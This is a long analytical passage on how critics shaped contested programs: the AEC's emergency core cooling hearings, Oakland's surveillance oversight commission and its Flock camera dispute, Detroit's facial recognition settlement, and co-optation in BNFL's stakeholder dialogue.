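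The papers and the questioning showed that the AEC's experts were divided. The staff presented five witnesses from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the AEC's contractor in Idaho, some of whom at first disagreed with parts of the staff's position. It also put on the record the views of two staff members who largely rejected its original position. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of up to fifteen outside experts who reviewed every reactor, was asked in writing about the criteria. It replied that some parts of the analysis had not yet been proved conservative, but it still thought that reactors could run without undue risk.

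Accounts differed on how much dissent there was. The staff called it the shadings of opinion one would expect in a hard technical field. In a 1973 lawsuit, Cherry described the AEC's scientific advisers as "virtually unanimous" that the criteria were insufficient. The Oak Ridge witnesses disputed the temperature limit, disagreeing partly with the staff and partly among themselves about what should replace it. Neither description fits this very well, but it was far more dissent than the public had known about in June 1971, and far more than opponents could have found without the access the lawyers had bargained for.

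At the hearing, the board refused to consider what might cause a loss-of-coolant accident or how likely one was, reasoning that the criteria already assumed a broken pipe. In their closing statement, the intervenors called the board's rulings on scope "prejudicial misconduct". The staff replied that the excluded subjects could still be raised in other proceedings, so nobody had lost anything.

The board needed some limit, since this one question had already taken over a hundred days. The Commission's final rule also defined the accident only as a pipe break. But at Three Mile Island in 1979, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. The limit made the AEC's hearing very unlikely to foresee such an accident, though a wider hearing might have missed it too.

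### What changed, and who changed it

The Commission announced its decision on 28 December 1973. The table compares the main requirements.

| Requirement | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at any one point | No separate limit | 17% of the cladding's thickness |
| Reaction across the whole core | 1% of the cladding | 1%, restated as a limit on hydrogen |
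| Shape of the core | Must still allow cooling | Kept, reworded |
| Long-term cooling | Required | Kept, reworded |
| Swelling and bursting of cladding | Not explicitly required in calculations | Must be included where predicted |

The 100°F drop in the temperature limit makes a substantial difference to oxidation. By the Baker–Just equation, which the AEC used for the reaction between zirconium and steam, cladding takes about 75% longer to oxidise to a given depth at 2,200°F than at 2,300°F.

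UCS called the old limit too high in October 1971, and in December an Oak Ridge research group said much the same in a letter to the director of regulation. Oak Ridge's embrittlement report, which *Fuel Behavior Under Loss-of-Coolant Accident Situations* still cites, followed in January 1972. The staff proposed changes that October, after months of questioning. They credited the lower limit to the embrittlement data, and the interim criteria had allowed from the start for new experiments to change the number. The evidence came from the AEC's laboratory, and the staff would probably have acted on it eventually. The intervenors made it harder to ignore and may have made the change come sooner.

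The opponents deserve less credit for the oxidation limit. A limit on temperature alone takes no account of time, and Oak Ridge had shown by early 1971 that cladding could turn brittle at 1,950°F if it stayed there long enough. The staff pointed out that the interim criteria had already foreseen a combined limit on temperature and oxidation. UCS could fairly claim that a numerical limit met part of its complaint about vagueness, but a reviewer with no opponents would very likely have reached the same rule.

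The new calculation methods had several sources. Oak Ridge had reported that cladding might swell by more than 100%, while industry tests had suggested at most 60%. Engineers had also learned that fuel pellets shrink in use, which widens the gap between pellet and cladding and leaves more heat in the fuel when an accident begins. UCS had criticized the computer codes, and members of the AEC's task force had done so before UCS published anything. Some changes replaced a crude, cautious assumption with a more detailed calculation, so the new methods were not stricter in every respect.

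The influence of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is easier to see in what it kept from changing. Its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) called the staff's proposal an improvement. The committee acknowledged evidence for relaxing some of the assumptions but wanted better proof first. It also wanted better cooling equipment, even in plants that already met the criteria, and especially in those whose owners had applied for construction permits after 7 January 1972. The Commission's main changes did not include better equipment.

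The opponents therefore probably changed the process behind the criteria more than the numbers in them. In June 1971 the AEC had already invited written comments and said it would consider an informal hearing. Even without intervenors, it would probably have adopted some later version of the criteria with a lower temperature limit and a limit on oxidation. But it had kept its test results from Congress, and it seems much less likely that it would have volunteered 50,000 pages of files and its own dissenting staff. The opponents' main contribution was to make the AEC defend its reasoning in front of people who had read its memos.

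The trial-type hearing also delayed the improvement. The staff set out the changes it wanted in October 1972, and plants ran under the weaker criteria until the Commission adopted the final rule fourteen months later. Part of the delay was for an environmental statement, and the cross-examination may have improved the proposal, but opponents who believed the plants were dangerous had reason to regret the delay.

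The reactors did become somewhat safer. In May 1973 the AEC's director of regulation estimated that the new rules would lower reactors' permitted power by an average of 5%, and by a little less for boiling-water reactors. A reactor at lower power has less heat to remove when a pipe breaks. The rest of the gain was a wider margin in a calculation, because no reactor had ever had the accident the rules described.

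### What the opponents did not get

UCS had asked for a moratorium, but the AEC kept licensing reactors. UCS raised thirty-one safety objections in the Pilgrim case. The licensing board rejected seventeen, UCS dropped three, and the board heard evidence on one. The board treated the rest as challenges to the cooling criteria and set them aside because the national hearing would cover them. Pilgrim received a full-power licence in September 1972, fifteen months before the national hearing led to a rule.

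UCS sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit. The court reasoned that intervenors could in effect impose a moratorium themselves if the AEC could not move such disputes into one proceeding and continue licensing. The judges also refused to treat disagreement among researchers as a reason to withhold licences. They wrote that scientists are rarely unanimous and that such a rule would replace the AEC's judgment with UCS's.

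The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth went further and tried to close twenty plants that were already running. In *Nader v. Ray* (1973), they argued before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the AEC had a legal duty to revoke the plants' licences, because meeting the interim criteria did not ensure that the cooling would work. The judge dismissed the case, partly because they had not first asked the AEC. They then asked the AEC, which refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

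The appeals court gave several reasons. The law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and no agency could guarantee more. Most of the witnesses in the cooling hearing had supported using the interim criteria until the Commission finished its review. Neither Nader nor Friends of the Earth had taken part in that hearing, so the judges would not let them reopen its subject outside it. Two of their lawyers, Cherry and Anthony Roisman, had helped negotiate the hearing's format in 1971.

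The AEC had also said that none of the experts Nader relied on supported shutting the plants. Scientists at Oak Ridge and Idaho had backed the intervenors on particular defects without accepting their conclusion. Deployers have reason to take such objections seriously, because people who wanted the program to continue had confirmed some of them.

The judges also worried that a shutdown would discourage regulators from reconsidering their rules. If an agency had to close or derate plants whenever a witness criticised its rules, they wrote, it could never look into stricter ones without calling its past work into question. A deployer will find this persuasive, because nobody invites criticism that automatically shuts down the program. An opponent can answer that the argument is one-sided, since the experts' doubts were good enough to change the rule for the future but not to stop a reactor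 running under the old one.

### The limits since 1973

The two limits far outlasted the agency that adopted them. At a 2007 advisory committee meeting, a speaker told the NRC that it had relied on the "famed 2200, 17 percent values" for more than thirty years. Utilities now keep fuel in reactors much longer than they did in 1973, so it reaches a higher burnup, meaning it has produced more energy. Since 1997, the NRC had been paying for research at Argonne National Laboratory to see whether the limits still held for such fuel.

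The later tests found a mechanism that the hearing's limits did not directly cover. Cladding absorbs hydrogen during normal operation, and according to the NRC, this hydrogen largely explains why well-used cladding turns brittle more easily. At another advisory meeting, a senior official said that the staff had started work on revising the oxidation criteria a decade earlier (NRC 2008, transcript).

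Engineers still consult the hearing's records. Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, searched them because they thought nobody could judge new cladding alloys correctly without knowing where the old limits came from. The more recent *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* explains that both limits were proxies for whether water could still cool the core. The separate requirement about the core's shape was meant to catch failures nobody had foreseen. One current concern of this kind is that pellets in long-used fuel may crumble and spill out of a burst tube. The record that opponents forced into the open has thus helped people trying to run reactors harder, which the opponents did not intend.

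### The objection that intervention only causes delay

The nuclear industry and its supporters in Congress replied that intervenors delayed plants the country needed, raised the price of electricity, and told experts little they did not already know. As early as 1965, an AEC review panel had been looking for ways to limit "harassment by intervenors" on irrelevant grounds. In 1972 Congress let the AEC issue temporary operating licences where power was short, so that plants would not have to wait for long hearings to finish.

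The complaint is partly right. The Oak Ridge and Idaho researchers had found the main defects before UCS wrote about them. Intervenors raised the same challenge in many separate cases, often without the witnesses needed to resolve it, and each repetition took time without adding knowledge. Outright opponents also gain from delay, so a utility had good reason to suspect that some questions were meant to cause it.

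The Pilgrim case shows roughly how much time the questions took. Its owner, Boston Edison, applied for an operating licence in January 1970. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee spent more than a year on the application before the public could request a hearing. The hearing on UCS's one remaining safety objection lasted three days, in December 1971. A second hearing, on environmental effects, followed in June 1972 because a court had ruled, in a separate case won by a citizens' group, that the AEC was neglecting those effects. The board decided on 13 September 1972, and Boston Edison received its licence two days later, while UCS was still appealing.

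So UCS's safety challenge probably accounted for little of the thirty-two months. Opponents as a whole accounted for more, if the environmental ruling counts as theirs. Pilgrim is only one plant, and its board no longer had to deal with the cooling dispute because the national hearing had taken it over. At other plants intervenors were still litigating that dispute, and the delay may have been longer.

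Some of the delay came from the AEC itself. In the spring of 1971, before the press had the story, its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, warned Congress that the Idaho results would hold up some licences. Walker reports that the agency had let spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fall from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, while it put money into a newer type, the breeder. A large test reactor meant to answer the cooling question was years behind schedule. Because the AEC was licensing plants before it had finished the research, its critics had a real question to ask, and the time spent answering it is hard to blame entirely on them.

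The AEC's own licensing boards sometimes took the opponents' questions seriously too. In December 1971 the board for Indian Point II announced that it lacked enough information to grant a licence, given the doubts about emergency cooling and the interim criteria. Its members had no stake in stopping nuclear power, and the interim criteria were supposed to reassure them, but they still had doubts after looking at the matter.

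The intervenors offered to stop repeating the same dispute in each licence case. In his letter, Cherry proposed taking it out of all the cases at once, because the opponents had very few technical people and the same ones were preparing for Point Beach in Wisconsin, Pilgrim, Shoreham on Long Island and Indian Point at the same time. Much of the work was unpaid. The *Affidavit of Myron M. Cherry*, sworn in a case about a plant at Midland, Michigan, describes local citizens who had given their own time and money, and a single hearing would have taken less of both.

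Later reformers tried instead to have objections heard earlier. *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative*, in Environmental Law Reporter, describes a federal proposal that would have let a utility get a site approved, for ten years, before it applied to build there. Local opponents could then have raised their objections to the site before construction money was at stake. That would have worked for an objection about an earthquake fault or a river, but it would have done little for the cooling dispute, which began when researchers in Idaho got an unexpected result while eleven plants were already running.

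## Opponents as authors of the rules for surveillance programs

In Oakland, people who had fought the Domain Awareness Center wrote the rules for it, whereas opponents in the reactor hearing could question the AEC's rules but not write them. Some of the Oakland opponents went on to review the city's other surveillance tools. That arrangement is more than ten years old, long enough to show which parts have lasted.

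### Cutting the center back

Oakland first considered the center in 2009, as a way to use federal port-security money. It was meant to combine the port's cameras, intrusion alarms and ship tracking in one system, so that staff would notice an emergency early. In 2013 city officials proposed extending it to the whole city. CityLab, a news site about cities, put the cost of the expanded project at $11 million. The reporter Ali Winston wrote that it might have included licence-plate readers, gunshot sensors and cameras in streets, schools and the Oakland Coliseum.

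The Center for Investigative Reporting revealed the expansion that July, and months of protest and angry council hearings followed. Hofer went to his first meeting of the opposition group in January 2014, after reading back issues of a local newspaper. He had no political connections, but San Francisco Public Press reported that within weeks he had meetings scheduled with council members.

On 4 March 2014 Oakland's city council limited its surveillance center, the Domain Awareness Center, to the port. *Creation of a Privacy Advisory Commission* (DeVries, 2015) reproduces the resolution in full. The resolution dropped 40 city traffic cameras, the gunshot sensors outside the port area, and the police and fire records systems. It barred staff from adding facial recognition or any other new capability without a council vote, and it required a privacy policy, written by a council-appointed advisory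 body, before the center could operate. It also authorised up to $1.6 million for a contractor to build the next phase, so the opponents got a much smaller center, though many of them had wanted none.

### Writing the policy

Council members chose who sat on the committee. Hofer chaired it, EFF took part, and another member, Phil Wolff, kept notes. City departments sent representatives, and Joe DeVries, an assistant to the city administrator, coordinated the work. It took more than a year.

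EFF knew that many residents opposed the center and played what it called a "very cautious role". But the council had already approved the port version, and a boycott would probably have left the drafting to city staff. Serving on the committee also let members influence policy beyond the center. Hofer later said that by the second meeting they knew Oakland needed a permanent body, since new technologies would keep arriving. They recommended one, along with an ordinance requiring public debate before the city bought any surveillance equipment.

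The council adopted the policy on 2 June 2015. Its main rules were:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | 41 listed situations at the port, such as a bomb threat, a container theft or a tsunami warning |
| Protests and other protected activity | No monitoring without reasonable suspicion of a crime and a written justification within eight hours |
| Access | Trained center staff, and other city and port employees who need the data for a listed use |
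| Retention | No recording except time-stamped "bookmarks" of listed uses |
| Sharing | Outside agencies need a warrant, a court order, or a council-approved agreement whose title says it allows sharing |
| Audits | Quarterly audits by a compliance officer and an annual report to the council in public |
| Changes | Review by a standing privacy committee, 30 days of public comment, a written reply from the agency and a council vote |

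The list of uses was still broad. EFF objected that police could apply "supply chain disruption" to a demonstration that blocked the port, but the phrase stayed. The policy also covered only the center's own system, not the port's separate security monitoring or a city sensor that police used outside that system.

The enforcement provisions weakened the most between draft and adoption. In the committee's February draft, published by the City of Oakland (2015), the compliance officer was the City Auditor or the auditor's designee. In the adopted policy, the compliance officer is a city employee who sets up the center's controls and then audits them. The City Auditor separately decides how often to review the center.

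The committee had also wanted to make violations a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or up to six months in jail, and to let injured people sue for damages. EFF considered both crucial to giving the policy "any real teeth". A later draft, the Oakland City Council's *Affirming the Right to Privacy*, marked them as needing further council action, and the adopted policy left them out. According to the resolution, the city needed a separate ordinance for such penalties and had to consult its employees' unions first. The later draft's title also contained the words authorising the center to start operating, but the adopted title dropped them, so the June vote set conditions for the center without formally authorising it to operate.

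### Whether the rules or the money protected people

In February 2015, four months before the council adopted the policy, EFF reported that the port had refused to pay for round-the-clock monitoring. Rules about what staff may watch have little effect in a center with no staff, so the lost funding probably protected people at the port more than the policy did, though the policy would have mattered much more if the commissioners had paid for the monitoring.

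Most of the protection for everyone else in Oakland probably came from the March 2014 cutback. The council made the cutback under heavy pressure from opponents, and it kept the city's cameras and sensors out of the center whether or not anyone was on duty. The opponents may also have contributed to the funding gap. The 2014 resolution committed no operating money and required staff to include two options in any later request, one in which the port paid a fair share and one with no extra city staff.

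The cutback disconnected the city's sensors from the center but did not remove them. Oakland's police still use gunshot sensors, and in July 2024 they began using licence-plate cameras from Flock Safety, which now has 290 across the city. Parts of the 2013 plan therefore exist as separate programs that the center's policy does not cover.

### The standing commission

In April 2015, before the permanent body existed, the council asked the committee for a policy on a second technology, a thermal-imaging camera for the police helicopter. The members drafted one in two meetings by adapting the center's policy. That autumn, DeVries recommended a permanent commission and cited this work as proof that such a body could protect civil liberties without hampering emergency work.

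The council created the Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, with nine unpaid seats and Hofer as chair. Its members in 2017 included a law professor, a former Oakland police officer, an immigrants' rights lawyer and a young Muslim community organiser. The commission's duties include drafting model legislation and holding public hearings, according to the City of Oakland's *Privacy Advisory Commission*.

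A 2018 ordinance gave the commission a regular advisory role in the city's decisions, but no veto. A department that wants a new surveillance technology writes an impact report and a use policy, the commission makes a recommendation, and the council decides. Each year the department reports on how it used the technology, and the commission advises the council that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the use should stop, or that the policy needs changing.

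Most of the commission's recommendations on record are approvals with conditions. Its 2017 policy on stingrays, devices that imitate phone masts to locate phones, lets only the police chief or assistant chief approve their use, or a lieutenant or above in an emergency. Officers must log the reason and result each time. At its April and June 2026 meetings, the commission endorsed ten annual reports, with one vote against one of them. These votes may mean that members have become comfortable with the police, or that departments have learned what members will ask. DeVries has said that writing the reports teaches staff to think about privacy, but the votes don't show which explanation is right.

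Refusals are rarer. In 2019 the commission unanimously backed an amendment from Hofer and a fellow member to ban city departments from using facial recognition. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California spoke in favour. The city's police were not using the technology, so the ban would have taken nothing away from them.

### The dispute over licence-plate cameras

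The police asked for a new two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock that would have kept the cameras they were already using and added about 40 that could turn and zoom. The commission voted 4–2 against it in October 2025 over data sharing and doubts about the vendor, according to the Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025).

About 200 people signed up to speak when a council committee took up the proposal in November, according to KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate*. The committee split 2–2, which temporarily blocked the contract. Briefly's news summary *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company* says that two privacy commissioners had resigned the week before and that one of them then sued the police department.

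Hofer and his nonprofit, Secure Justice, sued Oakland over the sharing of license plate data. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) quotes his claim that police in other states were using Flock's databases to prosecute people who came to California for reproductive or gender-affirming care. He also alleged that Flock had given data directly to federal immigration authorities.

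On 16 December the full council approved the plan 7–1. Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) lists Rowena Brown, who had voted against it in committee, among the seven.

By August 2026 the city had still not signed the contract, so the police had none of the new cameras. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who follows the council said nobody seemed to know why, and mentioned speculation that the city was waiting for the outcome of pending litigation. If so, Hofer's lawsuit has delayed the cameras for longer than the commission's vote did. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026) reported that other Bay Area cities have been tightening their rules on Flock or leaving it, so public opinion may also have made officials hesitate.

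The commission also lost members because of the dispute. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September 2025 lists seven members and two vacancies. By June 2026 the commission had five members, the minimum it needs to hold a vote.

### Whether departments comply

In GovTech's *Does Your City Need a Local Privacy Commission?*, published about six years after the commission began, Hofer accused police of keeping plate data longer than the rules allowed and of no longer doing required audits. DeVries, by then the city's chief privacy officer, did not deny either charge. He thought newer staff had misunderstood the retention rule, and said officers stopped auditing when their automatic software became outdated and the manual method was cumbersome. Hofer also accused police of repeatedly lying to the commission in their statistics. That charge is harder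 to establish because commissioners cannot compel departments to answer them and cannot look in criminal databases to check the figures.

The latest evidence is the police department's plate-reader report for 2025, included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's June *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The cameras read plates 638.7 million times that year, and the police credited them with helping to make 162 arrests. The department said it knew of no violations of its policy. It had checked 496 randomly chosen searches and found that all of them listed a crime and 488 listed a report or incident number.

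That audit is better than none, but it showed only that officers had filled in the form, not that their reasons were true. It also covered only the department's own searches. The report lists 68 other agencies that had access to Oakland's data in 2025. Each had signed a form promising to search only when it had a need and a right to know. The department reasoned that any search an agency made after signing met the policy, but a signed promise doesn't show that the agency kept it. In nearby Mountain View, an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access the city's plate data without its police knowing.

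The report also gives conflicting figures for the number of vehicles the cameras helped police recover in 2025, with 174 in one passage and 25 in a table on the next page. The commission still voted 5–0 to tell the council that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe.

A month later the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July listed allegations that two intelligence-sharing bodies had accessed Flock data in violation of state law. One was the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which appears on the police's list of agencies with access in 2024 but not in 2025. The allegations are not findings, but they concern a risk that critics had raised eleven years earlier. In 2015 EFF named the same center when it warned that Oakland's ties to outside agencies could undermine the Domain Awareness Center's policy.

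The committee's 2015 policy barred outside agencies from getting data from the center, which had lost its funding for staff, without a warrant, a court order or an agreement approved by the council. A looser rule applied to the plate cameras, which recorded more than a million plates a day. The police granted access to that data themselves and logged each approval in a spreadsheet.

The police tightened their sharing rules in 2026. The new policy bans the use of plate data for immigration enforcement, which the old form for outside agencies had not mentioned, and requires a "two-key" approval for each new agreement. The department attributed the changes to a council resolution. The commission in its vote, Hofer in his lawsuit and the crowds at the hearings had all raised the same concerns, so the changes can't be credited to any one critic. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission has since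 turned to federal partners, and its *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026) for September includes police agreements with two federal task forces.

### The Detroit settlement

Critics in Detroit won rules on police use of facial recognition through a lawsuit. Police had used the software to compare security video from a watch store with driver's licence photos. It wrongly flagged Robert Williams as a likely match for a man in the video, and police accused him of shoplifting. The ACLU represented him in a lawsuit filed in April 2021, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Williams welcomed the safeguards, but he told reporters that "what we would like for them to do is not use it at all", according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024).

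The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* sets out the main limits. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows a facial recognition search. They also may not hold a line-up based on a facial recognition lead unless they first have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.

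The line-up rule closes a loophole that a ban on arrests alone would have left. The software looks for faces that resemble the one in the video, so even the wrong people it returns tend to look like the culprit. A witness who sees one of them in a line-up is likely to pick that person, and the police then seem to have a second piece of evidence. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this "a rigged lineup" and says it led to every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit.

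The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also gave the department's Civil Rights Division 180 days to audit old cases. According to Acker and O'Hara (2023), in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the audit covers every case since 22 February 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a facial recognition lead, or such a lead and a line-up, the police must tell the prosecutor, who can then inform the defence. Officers must also be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.

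Some of these rules came from outside the lawsuit. Detroit's police told Michigan Public that after Williams's arrest they had written a policy specific to facial recognition, with three independent sign-offs (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). In August 2023, while the case was still going on, a woman who was eight months pregnant said that police had wrongly charged her with carjacking. The police chief then announced that officers would need evidence against a suspect besides a facial recognition match (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*). The department might have kept some of these limits anyway, but the settlement added the audit and barred the department from dropping the limits once public attention faded.

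These accounts date from the weeks around the settlement, so they show what Detroit agreed to do but not how its officers have behaved since. The audit is the easiest obligation to check because it was due around the end of 2024 and should have produced a list of cases.

### Committee rules and court-enforced rules

Both cities negotiated their rules with critics, and both sets of rules let the police keep using the technology. They differ in what happens after a breach. A federal court can enforce the Detroit agreement for four years, so the ACLU can return to court if the police ignore a term. During that time, according to the ACLU (2024), the city may not weaken the protections and must tell the ACLU of Michigan about any change before adopting it. In Oakland, the commission can only advise the council, which may disagree, as it did over Flock. Critics there who want a judge to intervene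 have to file a new lawsuit, as Hofer has done more than once.

The lawsuit also gave the critics better information. The ACLU of Michigan says it uncovered failures in Detroit's use of the technology through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. In Oakland, Hofer complained that his commission had to take the police department's figures "at face value". In the terms of the earlier worked example, the Detroit lawyers were critics with access, while Oakland's commissioners had a formal role but not much more access than the public.

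Oakland's approach covers much more than Detroit's. The Detroit agreement applies to one technology in one police department, and the court's power to enforce it ends in 2028. Williams could sue only because the police had already wronged him. Oakland's ordinance applies to every new surveillance technology in every city department before anyone uses it, and it has no end date. The commission can also recommend refusing a technology outright, as it did with facial recognition, whereas the ACLU settled for limits on a tool its client wanted stopped.

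A city may prefer a commission because the council makes the final decision, but for the critics that is the main drawback. Hofer still recommends the model to other cities, but he would add an inspector general to do audits on the commission's behalf and a lawyer to help force departments to meet their obligations. DeVries thinks more privacy staff would solve many of the problems. More staff might have kept the old audits going, but checking what 68 outside agencies did with Oakland's data would require someone with the power to demand their records.

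## Co-optation: when taking part costs critics their independence

Hofer spent years on Oakland's privacy commission and still sued the city, but many campaigners would call him an exception. They expect an organisation that gives its opponents a seat to gain more from the arrangement than the opponents do, which is usually called co-optation.

### What co-optation means

The American sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and supplied electricity and fertiliser in the rural South. By his definition, an organisation co-opts people when it brings them into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat.

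Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an agency publicly sets up committees or associations because it needs people's consent or help. Members share responsibility for decisions and the work of carrying them out, while the agency keeps the power to decide. His main example was the TVA's local farmers' associations, which helped run its fertiliser program. In informal co-optation, the agency gives real influence, usually without announcing it, to a group strong enough to damage it. The TVA did this with the region's agricultural colleges and the farm interests behind them. Selznick argued that, in return for their support, it gave up its policy of publicly owning wide strips of land around its reservoirs. A deployer that invites in a powerful group may therefore end up changing its own policies.

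People who complain that advisory boards co-opt critics usually mean formal co-optation, in which an organisation brings opponents into its structure in a way that reduces the threat they pose without giving them matching power.

William Gamson, another American sociologist, tried to count how often this happens. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether each group's antagonists came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman, for example by consulting or negotiating with it, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages.

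| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonists accepted the group | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Antagonists did not accept it | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Co-optation was the rarest outcome, and 20 of the 25 groups that won acceptance also won something for their members. This doesn't show that acceptance led to those gains, since a group's strength might have won it both. Groups that wanted to displace their antagonists did much worse than the others, and critics who want a technology stopped are more like those groups than like a union asking for recognition.

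Gamson's categories are also hard to apply to a critic who asks for a program to end and gets a safeguard. The Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen dealt with that case in *The Politics of Abolition* (1974), which drew on his work with KROM, an association that campaigned against prisons. In his terms, a positive reform improves a system and so strengthens it, as better workshops might do for a prison. A negative reform removes part of the system, as when Norway abolished forced labour for vagrants in 1970, which KROM had campaigned for.

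Mathiesen advised abolitionists to work for negative reforms and to avoid committing themselves in advance to a replacement for what they wanted removed. Once they offer one, officials can judge it by the prison's own purposes and conclude that it falls short. He also thought authorities could easily dispose of a critic by treating her demands either as too unrealistic to need an answer or as a version of what the system was already doing. To avoid both, she had to contradict the system while competing with it for the same people's support.

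By this test, Oakland's removal of 40 traffic cameras from its surveillance center was a negative reform and its quarterly audits were a positive one. The test is harder to apply when removing part of a system makes the rest easier to approve. American opponents of the death penalty have argued about this problem for decades.

### The argument against taking part

The co-optation argument has four premises. Critics who take part gain access to people and information. They keep that access only by showing restraint, for example by respecting confidences or softening what they say in public. Their restraint weakens outside pressure on the organisation. Finally, the program changes little in return. If all four are true, the critics have given up their main source of influence and received almost nothing for it.

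Each premise can be false even if the others are true. A company might invite critics in and show them nothing, or critics might take part and keep protesting. The premise about change is the hardest to test, because it means comparing what critics won by taking part with what they would have won by staying outside, and critics who stay outside often lose too.

### BNFL: access and restraint

BNFL's main business at Sellafield was reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Environmental groups wanted reprocessing to stop. By the end of the company's six-year dialogue with its critics, more than 70 organisations and about 200 people were involved, according to The Environment Council's *Overview of the BNFL National Stakeholder Dialogue 1998-2004* (2004). They included regulators, unions, customers and local councils as well as opponents.

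BNFL paid for the process, and The Environment Council, an independent charity, ran it. A Main Group, typically around 80 people, met about every nine months and chose the subjects. Working groups of about 20 wrote reports with recommendations, and BNFL kept the final decision. This was close to Selznick's formal co-optation, since the critics helped devise options but could not choose among them.

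The declared aim was to inform BNFL's decisions about improving its environmental performance "in the context of their overall development", which presupposed that the company would continue. At the first meeting, the participants ranked reprocessing as their top concern, but they began with waste and radioactive discharges, where some agreement seemed more likely. The working groups on spent fuel and plutonium came more than a year later.

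Critics did get to question BNFL's technical staff and senior managers, and the working groups published their reports. After BNFL's chief executive, Norman Askew, announced closure dates for its oldest reactors in May 2000, the company set up a "bridge mechanism" to warn environmental groups of such announcements. But in CAG Consultants' *An Evaluation of the BNFL National Stakeholder Dialogue* (2004), a respondent complained that BNFL gave information to the technical consultants on its own side and not to the green groups' advisers.

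The ground rules of the BNFL National Stakeholder Dialogue also restrained participants by protecting confidential information, which some found crippling. In a survey reported in its *Evidence Report* (2002), one participant said they could not speak freely to the people they represented because of "the restrictions of secrecy". Another asked how anyone could act without being able to pass on important information.

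The same survey has some evidence that restraint reduced outside pressure. One respondent wrote that the work was taking resources from the usual activities of Nuclear Free Local Authorities, an association of councils opposed to nuclear power. Another thought the process had "tempered" parts of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND)'s approach, though not necessarily what its ordinary members did. A third had urged others to focus more on dialogue and less on "actions". Christine Brown, a BNFL technical expert, hoped that challenging the critics' perceptions would "gradually moderate views".

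About 62% of respondents said that the dialogue had not significantly influenced their organisation's thinking, and most of those who reported a significant influence came from BNFL or the unions. A respondent whose group had withdrawn said that looking further into the issues had confirmed its opposition to the industry. These are self-assessments, and people might not notice that their own views had drifted. Still, they suggest that taking part used up the critics' time and limited their freedom to speak more than it changed their views.

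### Why Greenpeace and others left

Greenpeace and the other groups that left did so partly to concentrate on campaigning. Some former participants also told CAG Consultants that BNFL had used their presence to give the process a false legitimacy. One suggested that taking part was meant to discredit them with their own supporters, and a few thought BNFL wanted to use up time that they would have spent campaigning against it. They also saw no evidence that the company was listening, and gave as an example its announcement about a new plant at Sellafield for making mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium.

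The evaluators called these minority positions, and they published no evidence that BNFL intended any of this. But meetings can exhaust a company's critics even if the company doesn't intend them to.

The departures worried the remaining participants at first. To fill the gap, the organisers relied on "reflectors", people who presented the general views of environmental groups without a mandate from them. By 2004 most participants were less concerned, and a minority thought the dialogue had improved because people had stopped restating fixed positions. The process had become more agreeable, which would appeal to a deployer, but partly because the people who disagreed most had left. A reflector can repeat a group's objections, but cannot say which concession would satisfy the group or threaten to withdraw on its behalf.

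### What changed at BNFL

In the 2002 survey, 50 of 152 questionnaires came back, 12 of them from BNFL. Of the 38 respondents from elsewhere, 24 (63%) scored the dialogue's influence on BNFL's thinking at 5 or less out of 10, and 28 (74%) scored its influence on BNFL's actions that low. Nine of the 24 gave exactly 5, so opinion on BNFL's thinking was less negative than the percentage suggests, but even among people still taking part, most saw little change in what BNFL did.

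BNFL's own account was more favourable. In 1998 the company expected it might reprocess fuel from its Magnox reactors, the oldest British type, until about 2023 or 2024. By 2002 it planned to stop in 2012. Cleaning up old waste at Sellafield had gone from a low priority to the highest, and BNFL had started research on immobilising plutonium in a solid such as a ceramic. Peter Manning, a BNFL participant, wrote that the dialogue had drawn attention to the discharges from Magnox reprocessing and helped change the closure dates.

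BNFL also faced other pressures at the time. Britain had agreed with other European countries to cut radioactive discharges to the sea, the government was planning a new body to take over the nuclear clean-up, and the company had recently been through a scandal over falsified data. Magnox reprocessing did not end until July 2022, ten years later than planned and close to the date in the 1998 strategy.

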